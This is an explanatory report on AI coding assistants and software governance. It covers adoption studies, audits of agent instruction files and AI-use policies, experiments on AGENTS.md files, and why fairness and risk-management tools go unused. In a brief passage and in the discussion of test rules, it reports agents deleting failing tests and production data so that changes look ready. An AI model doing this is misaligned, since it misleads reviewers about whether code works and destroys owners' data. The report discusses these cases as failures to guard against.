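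The same thing could easily happen in industrial or embedded software, which runs inside machines and often needs testing on physical equipment. Suppose a lift manufacturer has one test rig, which can test four changes a day at two hours each. If the developers go from three changes a day to six with AI, the queue grows by two changes every day. After 20 working days, 40 changes are waiting, enough to keep the rig busy for another ten days, and a coding assistant that produced changes even faster would make the queue longer.

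Booking.com's more than 3,000 developers lacked training in coding assistants, and their use of them was uneven at first. After developers learned to give the assistant clearer instructions and more context, the company saw up to 30% more merge requests (another name for pull requests). This is again a count of activity, and "up to" means that many developers may have gained less.

Sabre, a travel technology company, tracked AI use through its logs for 18 months. Adoption reached 74% of developers, but only 25% of users had tried newer features such as agents, the kind of tool that would change the company's working methods most. Sabre responded by adding training and having colleagues share what they had learned.

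A consultant whom DORA interviewed described a different problem, poor access to data. Many of the consultant's clients kept information in different formats all over the company. An assistant that can't find the current description of a payment system has to guess how it works, and developers then have to find the wrong guesses.

Teams can also lack agreed checks. Gene Kim, who wrote the foreword to DORA's report, has seen AI silently delete tests and even production data. If an agent deletes a failing test, the remaining tests pass and the change looks ready. A team could prevent this by requiring a person to approve any change that removes a test, but somebody has to set up that rule and keep it switched on.

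### Approved and unapproved tools

One developer told DORA that they hadn't tried AI earlier because nobody at work was talking about it. The company had an AI policy, but it mostly covered what confidential client information people could enter. The developer had no clear sign that using AI was allowed and didn't want to use it in secret, though they didn't expect to get into trouble. They might have used it more with some encouragement.

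DORA repeatedly found this kind of uncertainty in its interviews, and points out that it can lead some people to use AI less than they are allowed to, for fear of breaking a rule, and others to use it in ways the company would forbid if it knew.

A list of approved tools addresses the uncertainty, but it doesn't make those tools useful. DORA's ROI report cites research by the MIT NANDA project on "shadow AI", in which employees used unauthorised consumer apps to get the benefits that official tools had failed to deliver. This may save them time, but the company can't control where its code and data go.

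Unapproved use also makes companies undercount how many developers use AI. If 30 of a company's 100 developers used the approved assistant and another 25 used personal chatbot accounts, the company's logs would show 30% adoption when the real figure was 55%. Managers might wrongly conclude that developers don't want AI and cancel a better tool.

Banning unapproved tools would not be enough, because people would still have their reasons for using them. It makes sense to find out those reasons before writing the rule. For instance, if the approved assistant can't read the company's code, giving it access may reduce unapproved use more than another warning would.

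### Spotify's response to more changes

InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that, as the number of changes merged each month more than doubled, Spotify reviewed how it protects quality and reliability. It made changes to testing, monitoring of live systems and its capacity to roll back to an earlier version when a release goes wrong. It also changed how it prioritises work and automates maintenance.

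A company that merges twice as many changes must halve the share that fail to keep the number of failures from rising, so controls that worked before may no longer be enough. Better tests can lower that share, while monitoring and rollback reduce the damage from the remaining failures.

The account comes from Spotify, and merging twice as many changes doesn't mean the company produced twice as much useful software. The case is better evidence of what a company must do to handle a large increase in changes than of how much it gains from them. A smaller company might also lack the engineers and money that Spotify had to rebuild its controls.

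### Will working methods catch up on their own?

One explanation for the gap between tools and methods is that methods always take longer to change. Harvey told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. On this view, companies with AI tools but old routines are at an early stage, and most will adapt.

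Some of the evidence fits. The link DORA found between AI use and throughput went from negative to positive within a year. At Sabre, satisfaction and reported time savings rose steadily as people gained experience.

People's own skills are the part of the problem most likely to improve with practice. A developer who uses an assistant every day will learn which tasks suit it, whether or not the company does anything. Practice won't give the assistant access to scattered company data or separate a team's software from a central business system. Those changes need a budget and authority that the developer who writes code faster often doesn't have.

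The time AI saves may not go into such work either. DORA's interviews suggest that some organisations respond to faster coding by expecting more output. One developer said project deadlines were now tighter because stakeholders expected features sooner. If managers use all the saved time for more output, a team can get faster every year and still have no time to improve its tests.

The companies that made progress also took specific steps, with Booking.com training its developers and Spotify rebuilding its controls. This supports the view that methods need deliberate investment, although companies that invested without making progress are less likely to publicise it.

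If methods simply lag, companies that buy AI tools and change nothing else should see their failure rates fall over the years, but if methods depend on investment, those rates should stay high. Testing this would require following the same teams for several years, which DORA's annual surveys don't do. For now, the investment view has more support for anything that a team shares, such as test systems, data access and rules for checking, but nobody has yet shown that investing in these brings AI-related failures back down.

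## Repository audits: written rules for AI coding and whether they are enforced

Writing rules for using AI takes much less work than building new test systems or improving data access. A developer can write them in an afternoon and save them in the repository as a text file. In public projects anyone can read these files, so researchers have counted them and compared their contents. It is harder to find out whether people and agents follow the rules, and whether the code is better when they do.

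### Instruction files and AI-use policies

An instruction file is meant for the coding agent, which reads it when it starts work. The usual names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. The online shop from the earlier examples might have this one:

> - Run all the tests before you finish a task.
> - A discount code is valid until the end of its expiry date, in the shop's time zone.
> - Never delete or weaken a test to make it pass.

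An AI-use policy is meant for the people who contribute code. The shop's policy might read:

> You may use AI tools. Name the tool in your pull request and describe what it did. Read and test the change yourself, and answer reviewers' questions in your own words. We close pull requests that break these rules.

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) found AI-use policies inside the agent instruction files of 34 popular repositories.

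### Requests, reviews and automatic checks

How reliably a rule like "never delete a test" is followed depends on how the team enforces it. If the rule is only written in the instruction file, the agent will probably comply, but nothing stops it from deleting a test. The team could also ask reviewers to look for deleted tests, which works as long as they remember and have time. Or it could have an automated check block any pull request that removes a test until someone approves it.

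Automated checks only work for things a computer can observe. A check can confirm that a pull request contains a statement about AI use, but not that the statement is true or that the contributor understands the code. A reviewer has to find that out by asking questions. So a project with few automated rules for AI is not necessarily careless.

### How many projects have instruction files

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 public GitHub repositories on 16 October 2026. These were all the projects GitHub's search returned with at least 1,000 stars, a change in the previous 90 days and one of 13 main programming languages. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. The share was 23.2% among projects with fewer than 5,000 stars and 59.6% among the 89 with more than 100,000. It also varied by language, from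 13% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript. Counting other formats, such as Copilot's instruction files, raises the overall share to 29.1%.

Zarzycki cites two lower estimates from earlier studies. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues estimated 5% for mature repositories, and Díaz and colleagues estimated 21.7% for repositories that already use agents. The studies also differ in which files they count.

Timing probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 26.3%. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues first published their estimate in October 2025. Of the 6,006 projects with instruction files in Zarzycki's census, only 1,295 had one by the end of 2025, according to their file histories. That is 5.7% of all the projects checked, though the share at the time would have been higher if other projects have since deleted their files.

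The 21.7% is more surprising, because projects that use agents should be more likely than others to have instructions for them. But a project may count as using agents after only a few agent commits, while projects with over 1,000 stars tend to have many contributors and so more reason to write things down. The figure is easy to confuse with the share of projects in the census that have an AGENTS.md file, which also happens to be 21.7%.

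### What the files require

The median project in the census has 818 words of instructions. On average, about half of the statements are rules, and the rest describe the project or point to commands and documents. This table shows how many of the projects with instruction files have at least one rule on each subject:

| Subject | Share of projects with instruction files |
|---|---|
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% |
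| Building and delivering the software | 72.6% |
| How the agent should work | 67.3% |
| Testing | 60.2% |
| Checking work before declaring it done | 49.7% |

These shares are rough because language models sorted the statements by subject. Zarzycki sorted 60 of the statements without seeing the models' answers and chose the same broad subject as they did for only 43% to 50% of them.

Few files require evidence that a change works. Of the 6,578 files analysed, 1,345 have rules on pull request descriptions, and 27.2% of those require a test plan or similar evidence. That is about 366 files, or under 6% of the total. Rules against weakening tests are rarer. They appear in 4.9% of the files with rules on writing tests, or about 2% of all files, even though agents have been known to delete failing tests.

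Projects also disagree about whether to credit AI tools, so a developer who contributes to several can't follow the same practice in all of them. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting an AI tool and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, more files require disclosure (5.7%) than forbid it (1.9%).

Seventy-four percent of the instructions come without a reason. Zarzycki leaves open whether reasons change what agents do. Reasons would help the people who maintain the file, because a developer who doesn't know why a rule exists can't tell when it is safe to remove.

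### Updates and copied text

Of the projects with instruction files, 81.8% had changed them at least once since creating them, though correcting a single typo counts as a change. But 42% of the projects had added their first file since May 2026, so many had revised their instructions within a few months.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite in company code. In 441 private repositories from 27 organisations, developers never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after first saving them. The data, which ended in February 2026, covered settings and reusable commands as well as instruction files. Popular open-source projects also have more outsiders to suggest corrections. The census therefore does not show that companies keep their files up to date.

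About a third of the instruction sets in the census (33.1%) show some sign of reused text or AI assistance:

- 15.8% contain text or headings typical of a command that generates an instruction file automatically.
- 1.6% contain a block that another tool inserted.
- 3.4% share a whole paragraph with files from at least two other owners.
- 17.7% first appeared in a commit that carried an AI tool's signature.

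The categories overlap, and none of them measures how much of the text is copied or generated. A developer may keep a generator's opening line and rewrite everything below it. But some tools leave no signature, so the true share could be higher than a third. Developers on projects with generated text had edited their files about as often as those on other projects, which suggests that they don't just generate a file and leave it unchanged.

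### Permission, disclosure and responsibility

Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI-use policies by hand. They found 245 of them by searching the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories, so about 12% of those projects had a policy the search could detect. The other 36 came from well-known projects and organisations such as the Linux kernel.

| Rule | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI for code | 83.3% |
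| Forbids AI for code | 14.9% |
| Forbids AI for communication, such as comments and discussions | 27.8% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor responsible | 43.4% |

More projects ban AI from conversations than from code. A maintainer who asks why a change is necessary wants to know whether the contributor understands it, and a chatbot's answer doesn't show that.

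Although 56.6% of policies don't mention responsibility, none of these releases contributors from it, so they are not necessarily lenient. Disclosure rules are often vague, and many apply only to "significant" or "substantial" AI use without defining those terms. The game engine Godot is an exception, with a policy that presumes changes under 15 lines are trivial.

The policies are also new. Of the 92 policies with their own file, projects created 84 in 2026 and had already revised about half. Some revisions tightened the rules, for instance by requiring proof that AI-assisted changes work.

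### How projects enforce their policies

Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions. Closing the pull request with little or no review made up 48.4% of them, banning or blocking the contributor 20.8%, and refusing contributions from fully autonomous agents 13.8%. These are shares of measures, not of projects. The 91 measures on closing pull requests come from at most 91 of the 281 policies, which is less than a third.

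Most of these measures depend on a maintainer noticing a problem. Deno, a tool for running JavaScript, rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed AI use, but the suspicion can be wrong. Maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label pull requests that seem to come entirely from AI, and these close automatically after three days unless a person responds. The llama.cpp project instructs autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets, which works only if the agent reads and follows the instruction.

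Hora and colleagues leave the question of whether people follow the policies to future research. They cite a 2019 study by Elazhary and colleagues, which found that most projects deviated from their own written contribution process. That study predates coding agents, but there is no obvious reason why projects would follow rules on AI more closely.

They also summarise *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, 2026), a separate analysis of 385 policies. It sorts the rules into transparency, responsibility, attribution, constraints and enforcement, and likewise finds that projects mainly regulate AI rather than ban it. After projects adopted a policy, contributors disclosed more AI use, maintainers became more engaged and review discussions became richer.

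The increase in disclosure suggests that at least some contributors respond to a written policy. The other results are harder to interpret. Maintainers may write a policy because they are already paying more attention to AI, and richer discussions may mean more work for reviewers. None of these results shows that the code improved.

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares the policies of six major open-source organisations and finds that none of their policies protects maintainers from excessive workload. Such rules exist elsewhere but are rare. Only three of the measures that Hora and colleagues counted limit the number of pull requests. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* proposes directly testing whether stricter policies work by sending agents' contributions to repositories with policies of different strictness and measuring rule-breaking, quality and the time maintainers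 spend.

### An audit of 50 repositories in June 2026

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, looked beyond the written policies to the project's whole process for accepting code. They audited 50 public GitHub repositories as they stood on 14 June 2026:

| Feature | Share of the 50 repositories |
|---|---|
| Automated build or test workflows for all code | 96% |
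| Instruction file for agents | 58% |
| At least one rule or other cue about governing AI | 50% |
| Cue about the contributor's accountability | 34% |
| Machine-readable or automatically enforced cue | 12% |
| Evidence required for AI-assisted or high-risk changes | 4% |

The 12% is six repositories and the 4% is two. Gao and colleagues deliberately chose a sample that included AI projects, security-sensitive software and infrastructure, as well as projects run by companies, foundations and volunteers. That is a reasonable way to check whether a gap occurs in many kinds of project, but the percentages don't apply to GitHub as a whole. For example, the share of repositories with instruction files is more than twice as high as in Zarzycki's census.

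The 12% includes projects whose policy is in a structured, machine-readable format even if no program acts on it, so the share of projects that automatically enforce a rule about AI could be lower.

However, nearly all the projects have automated workflows that apply to every change, including those written by AI. A project with strict tests and no AI policy may catch more of an agent's mistakes than one with a long policy and weak tests. The audit is good evidence that few of these projects have extra requirements for AI-written code, but it doesn't show that this code goes unchecked.

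Gao and colleagues also report that no project had a single arrangement covering risk levels, evidence, accountability and conditions for review. They designed a governance tool that provides the same four things, so the result partly reflects how they defined such an arrangement. The definition was also hard to apply. When a second person independently classified 15 repositories, the two mostly disagreed about whether scattered rules added up to a project-wide arrangement, and the researchers replaced their original categories.

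In a test of the tool, 15 people reviewed changes with the help of AI agents. They identified the project's risk level correctly in 37 of 38 tasks with the tool's materials and in 15 of 37 without them. This is unsurprising, since the materials included a summary of the risk. The test shows that reviewers can use such information, but not that maintainers would keep supplying it.

### Whether projects with written rules get better code

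In the second part of their study, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used data from *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, the follow-up to the Cursor study. They divided 509 open-source projects that had adopted agents into 236 with no AI configuration files in November 2025 and 273 with at least one. Then they compared each group with similar projects that had not adopted agents, using the same method as the Cursor study. The main results cover projects where an agent was the first AI tool the researchers could detect:

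| Change after adopting an agent | No configuration | Some configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Warnings about likely faults | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Projects with configuration files added more code than projects without them, but their complexity rose about half as much. This is the most encouraging result so far for written rules, but there are several reasons not to expect the same benefit from adding a file.

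One is that the difference itself is uncertain. Each group's increase in complexity is statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the two increases differ significantly. The published standard errors allow a rough check. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, the effects are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is

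√(0.118² + 0.077²) ≈ 0.14

The difference of 0.187 is about 1.3 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. This is an approximation, because the groups share comparison projects and their estimates aren't fully independent. For warnings, the difference is smaller than its standard error.

Configuration files also can't explain anything that happened before they existed, and only 3.8% of the configured projects in the main comparison had saved one before the month they adopted an agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that some teams wrote rules in response to poor code, which would make the files look less useful than they are. But teams that were already doing well with agents may have been more likely to keep using them and write rules, which would make the files look more useful.

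Better-run teams may also be more likely to write such files. Before adopting agents, the two groups were similar in age, but the configured projects were more popular, with a median of 174 stars compared with 55. By November 2025 they also had a median of 389 pull requests compared with 87. Comparing changes instead of levels doesn't remove the advantage of a team that starts reviewing code more strictly after adopting an agent. Such a team's code might stay just as good without the instruction file.

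The configured projects may also have used better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge these explanations and present their findings as hypotheses to test. They still recommend that teams write a rules file and coding standards early. That is sensible because it takes little effort, but it may not halve the rise in complexity.

### Experiments with and without instruction files

Giving the same agent the same task with and without an instruction file can separate the file's effect from the team's. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues did this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) with four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. They used 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and 300 tasks from 11 popular projects without them. For both sets, they also had the agents generate instruction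 files. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be due to chance. Generated files lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other, which could also be due to chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, which matters because many projects start from a generated file. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by an average of 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, and developers' files by an average of about 19%.

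The agents followed the instructions. When the file mentioned uv, a Python tool, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Descriptions of the project's layout, which many files include, didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that agents finished tasks faster with an AGENTS.md file than without one. They suspect that a description of the project's structure saves the agent from exploring, a benefit that Gloaguen and colleagues looked for and didn't find.

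The choice of agent doesn't fully explain the conflict. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, notes that Lulla and colleagues tested agents from the Codex family. But the other experiment also tested Codex with GPT-5.2, and its average cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task with a developer's file, though with wide margins of error. Khatri also points out that Lulla and colleagues did not control for how the agent received the instructions. An agent given the whole file at the start may behave differently from one that looks up the relevant part when needed. The projects and tasks also differed, and a file may save time in a confusing repository but only add reading in a tidy one.

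Neither experiment contradicts the results on complexity. An agent can pass every test with code that is hard to maintain, and Gloaguen and colleagues didn't measure maintainability. They also rewrote the descriptions of the 138 tasks to be precise and detailed, which left less for an instruction file to add. A developer who types "fix the expired discount codes" gives the agent much less information. The models Gloaguen and colleagues tested are also older than the current ones, which may need less help navigating a project or may make better use of the rules.

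Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and writing down only what the agent can't find elsewhere in the repository, such as an unusual convention. The shop's rule about when discount codes expire qualifies, because an agent could reasonably guess wrong. The rule about deleting tests may also be worth keeping, but the shop would still need an automated check to enforce it, because the rule is only a request.

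## Studies of open-source governance tools: why availability does not lead to routine use

An instruction file can affect an agent as soon as somebody saves it in the repository. Most other governance tools do nothing until an organisation decides to install them, fill them in or give someone responsibility for them. They take several forms:

- Fairness and audit toolkits are code libraries that measure whether a model treats groups of people differently. Some also try to correct the difference.
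- Documentation templates, such as datasheets for data and model cards for models, list what a team should record.
- Risk frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe how an organisation should find and manage the risks of AI.
- Enforcement software checks what an agent is about to do and blocks actions that break a rule.

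Many of these tools are free, so price can't explain why they go unused. Much of the evidence comes from teams that build machine-learning models, not teams that use coding assistants, because researchers have studied fairness toolkits in particular depth.

### Stars, downloads and awareness

The two best-known fairness toolkits are IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which Microsoft started and a community now maintains. Each has well over a thousand GitHub stars, but starring a project takes one click, and people rarely remove the star when they lose interest.

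In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for 13 fairness libraries to find out who uses them. The search returned 1,885 repositories, but only 204 remained after they checked the code. Some of the projects they removed mentioned a library only in a comment, some imported it without ever calling it, and some used an unrelated library with the same name. They also left out real-world projects with a single contributor, which they treated as private.

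The remaining 11% shows that searching for a library's name can greatly overstate its use. It isn't an adoption rate, because many of the discarded projects had nothing to do with fairness and the search didn't cover companies' private code. Even some of the 204 projects are doubtful cases. People had built a number of them to learn about fairness, and one called only a function that converts data into another format, which has no effect on fairness.

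Download counts mislead in the opposite way to stars, because a single project can generate thousands of downloads. If a team's automated checks install a library 50 times a day, the library gains 1,000 downloads in 20 working days, whether or not anybody reads the results. Awareness is even weaker evidence of use, since a manager who has heard of the NIST framework may never have tried it.

### Practitioners trying fairness toolkits

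*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to observe people using these toolkits on a task. The participants were 11 industry practitioners who had all faced fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. They first built a model to predict which students at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. Then, in an hour-long interview, they explored AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, chose one and tried to apply it while thinking aloud.

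Most participants copied code straight from the toolkits' tutorials. Only one tried to reason through what a particular fairness measure or choice of sensitive feature would mean for these students.

The choice of fairness measure matters because the measures can conflict. Suppose 40 of 100 rural students and 20 of 100 urban students need tutoring, and the school has 60 places. One common measure, demographic parity, requires the model to select the same share of each group, so 30 students from each. At least ten rural students who need help would miss out, and at least ten urban students who don't need it would get a place. Another measure, equality of opportunity, requires students who need help to have the same chance of a place in both groups. The model can satisfy it by selecting exactly the 60 who need tutoring. Someone who copies demographic parity from a tutorial about a different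 problem would get a program that runs but allocates tutoring badly.

The toolkits also influenced what participants tried to predict. Of the seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a student's grade, five switched to sorting students into categories because the toolkits supported that better. Seven of the nine who regarded sex as a sensitive feature tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. This often fails because other information about a student can reveal them indirectly.

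Participants knew they lacked some of the necessary knowledge, and a code library can't give them access to the experts who have it. Several wanted to ask education or legal experts before building anything. In an accompanying survey, 21 of 27 respondents said they would consult legal and regulatory experts about a fairness problem, and 20 said they would consult experts in the business area.

The time limit may have encouraged copying. But participants said they would work the same way in their jobs, and 14 of 24 survey respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution. The study covers only people's first encounter with a toolkit, so it can't show how they would use one after months of practice.

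### Which attitudes predict use

Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, looked for factors that predict whether software practitioners use fairness toolkits. They surveyed 181 people through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and gave priority to those who already knew such toolkits. A quarter were developers or programmers, and 15% were project managers.

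The survey used UTAUT2, a standard model of technology adoption in which people's beliefs about a tool affect whether they intend to use it, and intention affects use. Habit and organisational support can also affect use directly. Voria and colleagues left out the model's price factor because most of the toolkits are free.

| Factor | Link with intention | Link with use |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting the toolkit to help with one's work | 0.47 | Through intention only |
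| Habit | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Organisational and technical support | Not significant | Not significant |
| Ease of use | Not significant | Not tested |
| Approval from colleagues and others | Not significant | Not tested |
| Enjoyment | Not significant | Not tested |
| Intention | | 0.16 |

The 0.47 means that, with the other factors equal, someone who expects a toolkit to be one standard deviation more useful than another person does will, on average, have an intention to use it that is 0.47 standard deviations stronger. The 0.54 is probably a misprint, because the test statistic beside it implies about 0.45. Habit is the strongest predictor of use with either value.

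That result is less informative than it looks. People who say that using a toolkit has become a habit will usually also say they use it often, so the two answers partly measure the same thing. Each person also gave both answers in the same survey, which measured use with a single question about frequency. The advice to "build a habit" also leaves out how people start using a toolkit.

The lack of a link with organisational support is also weak evidence that support doesn't matter. Voria and colleagues looked for people who already knew the toolkits, so their sample would have missed practitioners who may never have got to know them because their employers gave them no time or training. The link between support and actual use was not far from statistical significance.

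### From machine-learning teams to coding teams

The findings about workflow probably apply best to teams that use coding assistants. *What Should I Do?* (2026) cites research by Russo, which found that compatibility with developers' existing workflows drove early adoption of AI tools. Copying an example without adapting it also occurs in the generated instruction files in many repositories.

Peer influence may not help governance tools spread as it does other developer tools. Voria and colleagues found no significant link between colleagues' approval and the intention to use a fairness toolkit, whereas *What Should I Do?* cites studies in which peers helped spread other developer tools. Developers can easily see and copy a colleague's choice of editor, but they can't easily see a colleague's fairness checks.

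Coding teams already use pull requests and automated tests, so they have an obvious place to put a new check. A rule such as "no agent may delete a test without approval" also needs far less expert judgement than deciding what counts as fair treatment of students. The difficulties that Deng and colleagues observed in choosing a fairness measure are therefore weak evidence about whether a coding team could use a simple rule checker.

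### The NIST framework and the authority to act

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. An organisation can complete many of these activities and document them without changing any decision about its AI systems.

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, used simulated employees rather than real organisations to test where this process might break down. They had the language model GPT-5.5 answer as if it worked for a lender, in one of four roles. The lender used either a conventional model that scores loan applications or an AI assistant that helps staff assess them. The simulated employee had to apply the framework to one of three problems, such as staff relying too heavily on the system. They collected five answers for each combination, 120 in total,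 and had a language model grade them.

| Simulated role | Turned the framework into suitable tasks | Connected the work to someone who could act | Produced governance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Executive of a business line | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

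Work has "governance value" here if it would improve the organisation's ability to notice a problem, make a decision or correct something. Every simulated employee could explain the framework and propose sensible tasks, but they differed when those tasks had to lead to a decision. The system owner is closest to daily use and may notice a problem first, but often can't stop the system or pay for a repair.

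The grading rules made some of this result likely from the start. An answer could get full marks for governance only if it connected the work to someone with authority, and some roles had more authority than others. The simulated staff were also unusually well informed about who was responsible for what. The test helps explain how a framework could fail, but it does not measure how many organisations use the framework or how often it fails in them.

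The type of system also mattered. Only 22 of the 120 answers described a convincing way to reduce risk, 17 for the scoring model and five for the assistant. A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that someone can adjust, whereas the risk from the assistant depends on how staff read and rely on its answers. A coding assistant is more like the assistant in the study, since the same tool can be safe or dangerous depending on how carefully the reviewer checks its code before approving it.

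### A start-up that shared the work

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a team at an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. The company already held a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its governance consisted mainly of what one employee, the AI governance officer, knew and of documents that colleagues rarely used. An auditor could correctly record that the company had a governance system even though most of its developers had little to do with it.

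In November 2025, eight staff members attended a 90-minute workshop on 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act. They described what they already did, suggested ways to meet each requirement and ranked the suggestions by impact and effort. The resulting tasks went into a 12-month plan and the company's normal project-management system.

Some requirements matched work the team already wanted to do. The act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and the developers wanted better records for tracing errors that customers reported. They installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records what an AI system does, and used it for both purposes. Other requirements needed almost no work. The product already told users when they were dealing with AI, so the team only had to document this.

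Developers expected technical documentation and formal risk management to take a lot of effort and have little impact. They called documentation's value beyond compliance "negligible".

After the workshop, participants said governance could improve the product, and several wanted to keep making decisions with the governance officer. But seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product quality for limited time and resources. The workshop made governance work visible to the whole team but added no staff or hours, and the officer kept final responsibility for compliance.

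The first author was that officer, so participants gave their opinions to a colleague who had organised the workshop. An outside facilitator took independent notes, which helps, but the survey answers weren't anonymous. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the plan for only eight weeks, too short to know whether the new tasks would continue through a busy product launch.

### Possible causes of non-use

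These studies, together with research on maintenance and company practice, point to six possible causes.

Several kinds of study support the explanation that governance tools go unused because they fit poorly with existing work. Ten of the 11 practitioners Deng and colleagues observed said a toolkit would have to fit easily into their current process before their workplace adopted it. Eight pointed out that Fairlearn works much like scikit-learn, a machine-learning library they already used. The start-up held its workshop during a strategy meeting it had already scheduled, so it did not need to find a separate day. However, most of this evidence is about what people say they need. Nobody checked whether the eight who liked Fairlearn's familiar design went on to use it.

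A tool can go unused when nobody is responsible for it, even if everybody approves of it. In the toolkit survey, five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it didn't and 11 weren't sure. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI, also found unclear responsibility for documentation. The start-up had a named owner and its chief technology officer's support, which was enough to produce a plan but hadn't been enough to involve the developers before the workshop.

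Tools also go unused when the people who do the work don't benefit from it. Suppose a risk form takes a developer 30 minutes per release and saves the legal team two hours. The company saves an hour and a half overall, but the developer loses time and will probably rush the form. The start-up's developers ranked requirements this way, with logging near the top and paperwork for auditors near the bottom. Voria and colleagues' finding that expected usefulness predicts intention also fits. This explanation is probably the best supported of the six, although the start-up was a single small company and the survey measured opinions.

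A governance tool can create problems for a company by finding faults in its products. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners who had asked users to help find harmful behaviour in AI products. The practitioners described worries about bad publicity and legal trouble. A company that finds a fault has to fix it, explain it or risk someone else discovering it, so some managers may prefer not to look for faults.

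Lack of expertise hinders people who have already decided to use a tool. Das and colleagues analysed 4,212 posts in the libraries' discussion pages and found that users struggled to work out what fairness meant in their situation and often asked which method to choose. Many people seem to turn to toolkits because they lack this knowledge. In Deng and colleagues' 2022 survey, 32 of 39 respondents said they would explore a toolkit to learn about fairness concepts. Better tutorials would help them but might also give them more code to copy.

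When enforcement is weak, people can skip the tool without consequence. Asked what influences their decision to test for fairness, 22 of 24 respondents said that demand from stakeholders was important. But requiring a test doesn't guarantee that it is done well. The 2026 review describes organisations in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare that made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it, and their testing remained improvised.

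Finally, a tool may go unused because it is no longer maintained. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) examined 62 open-source fairness repositories and found that only 20 were actively maintained. A library that nobody updates can stop working when the software it depends on changes. Several participants in the 2022 study liked Fairlearn's visual dashboard, partly because it would help them explain results to colleagues, but Fairlearn's developers had stopped working on the dashboard by the time the study came out.

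Poor maintenance is a weaker general explanation for low use than the figure of 20 in 62 suggests. The list includes small projects that may never have had many users, and a simple ethics checklist doesn't need frequent updates. People found the two most-studied toolkits hard to apply even though they were well documented. Low use may also cause poor maintenance, because volunteers have little reason to repair a tool that nobody needs.

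### Defaults, automation and legal duties in security tools

Open-source security tools raise similar questions because they also protect against problems that may never occur. Three common kinds require very different amounts of effort from developers.

A dependency-update tool, such as GitHub's Dependabot, checks whether the outside code a project uses is out of date. When it finds a newer version, it opens a pull request with the change already made. The pull request appears in a place developers already check, the project's tests run as usual, and a developer only has to decide whether to merge it.

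OpenSSF Scorecard, from the Open Source Security Foundation, rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10, for example by checking whether it protects its main branch. Anyone can run it on a public project without asking the maintainers. Some maintainers may not know their project has a score, so counting scored projects would be a poor measure of adoption. Maintainers must also find time to fix the problems behind a low score.

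A software bill of materials lists the components inside a piece of software. It is most useful when someone discovers a fault in a component and needs to know which products contain it. That person is often a customer, so developers may see the list as work that mainly benefits someone else. Legal duties can change this. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose obligations take effect in stages, requires manufacturers to produce such a list. Software can generate it automatically, but a company that never searches the list meets the duty without gaining much protection.

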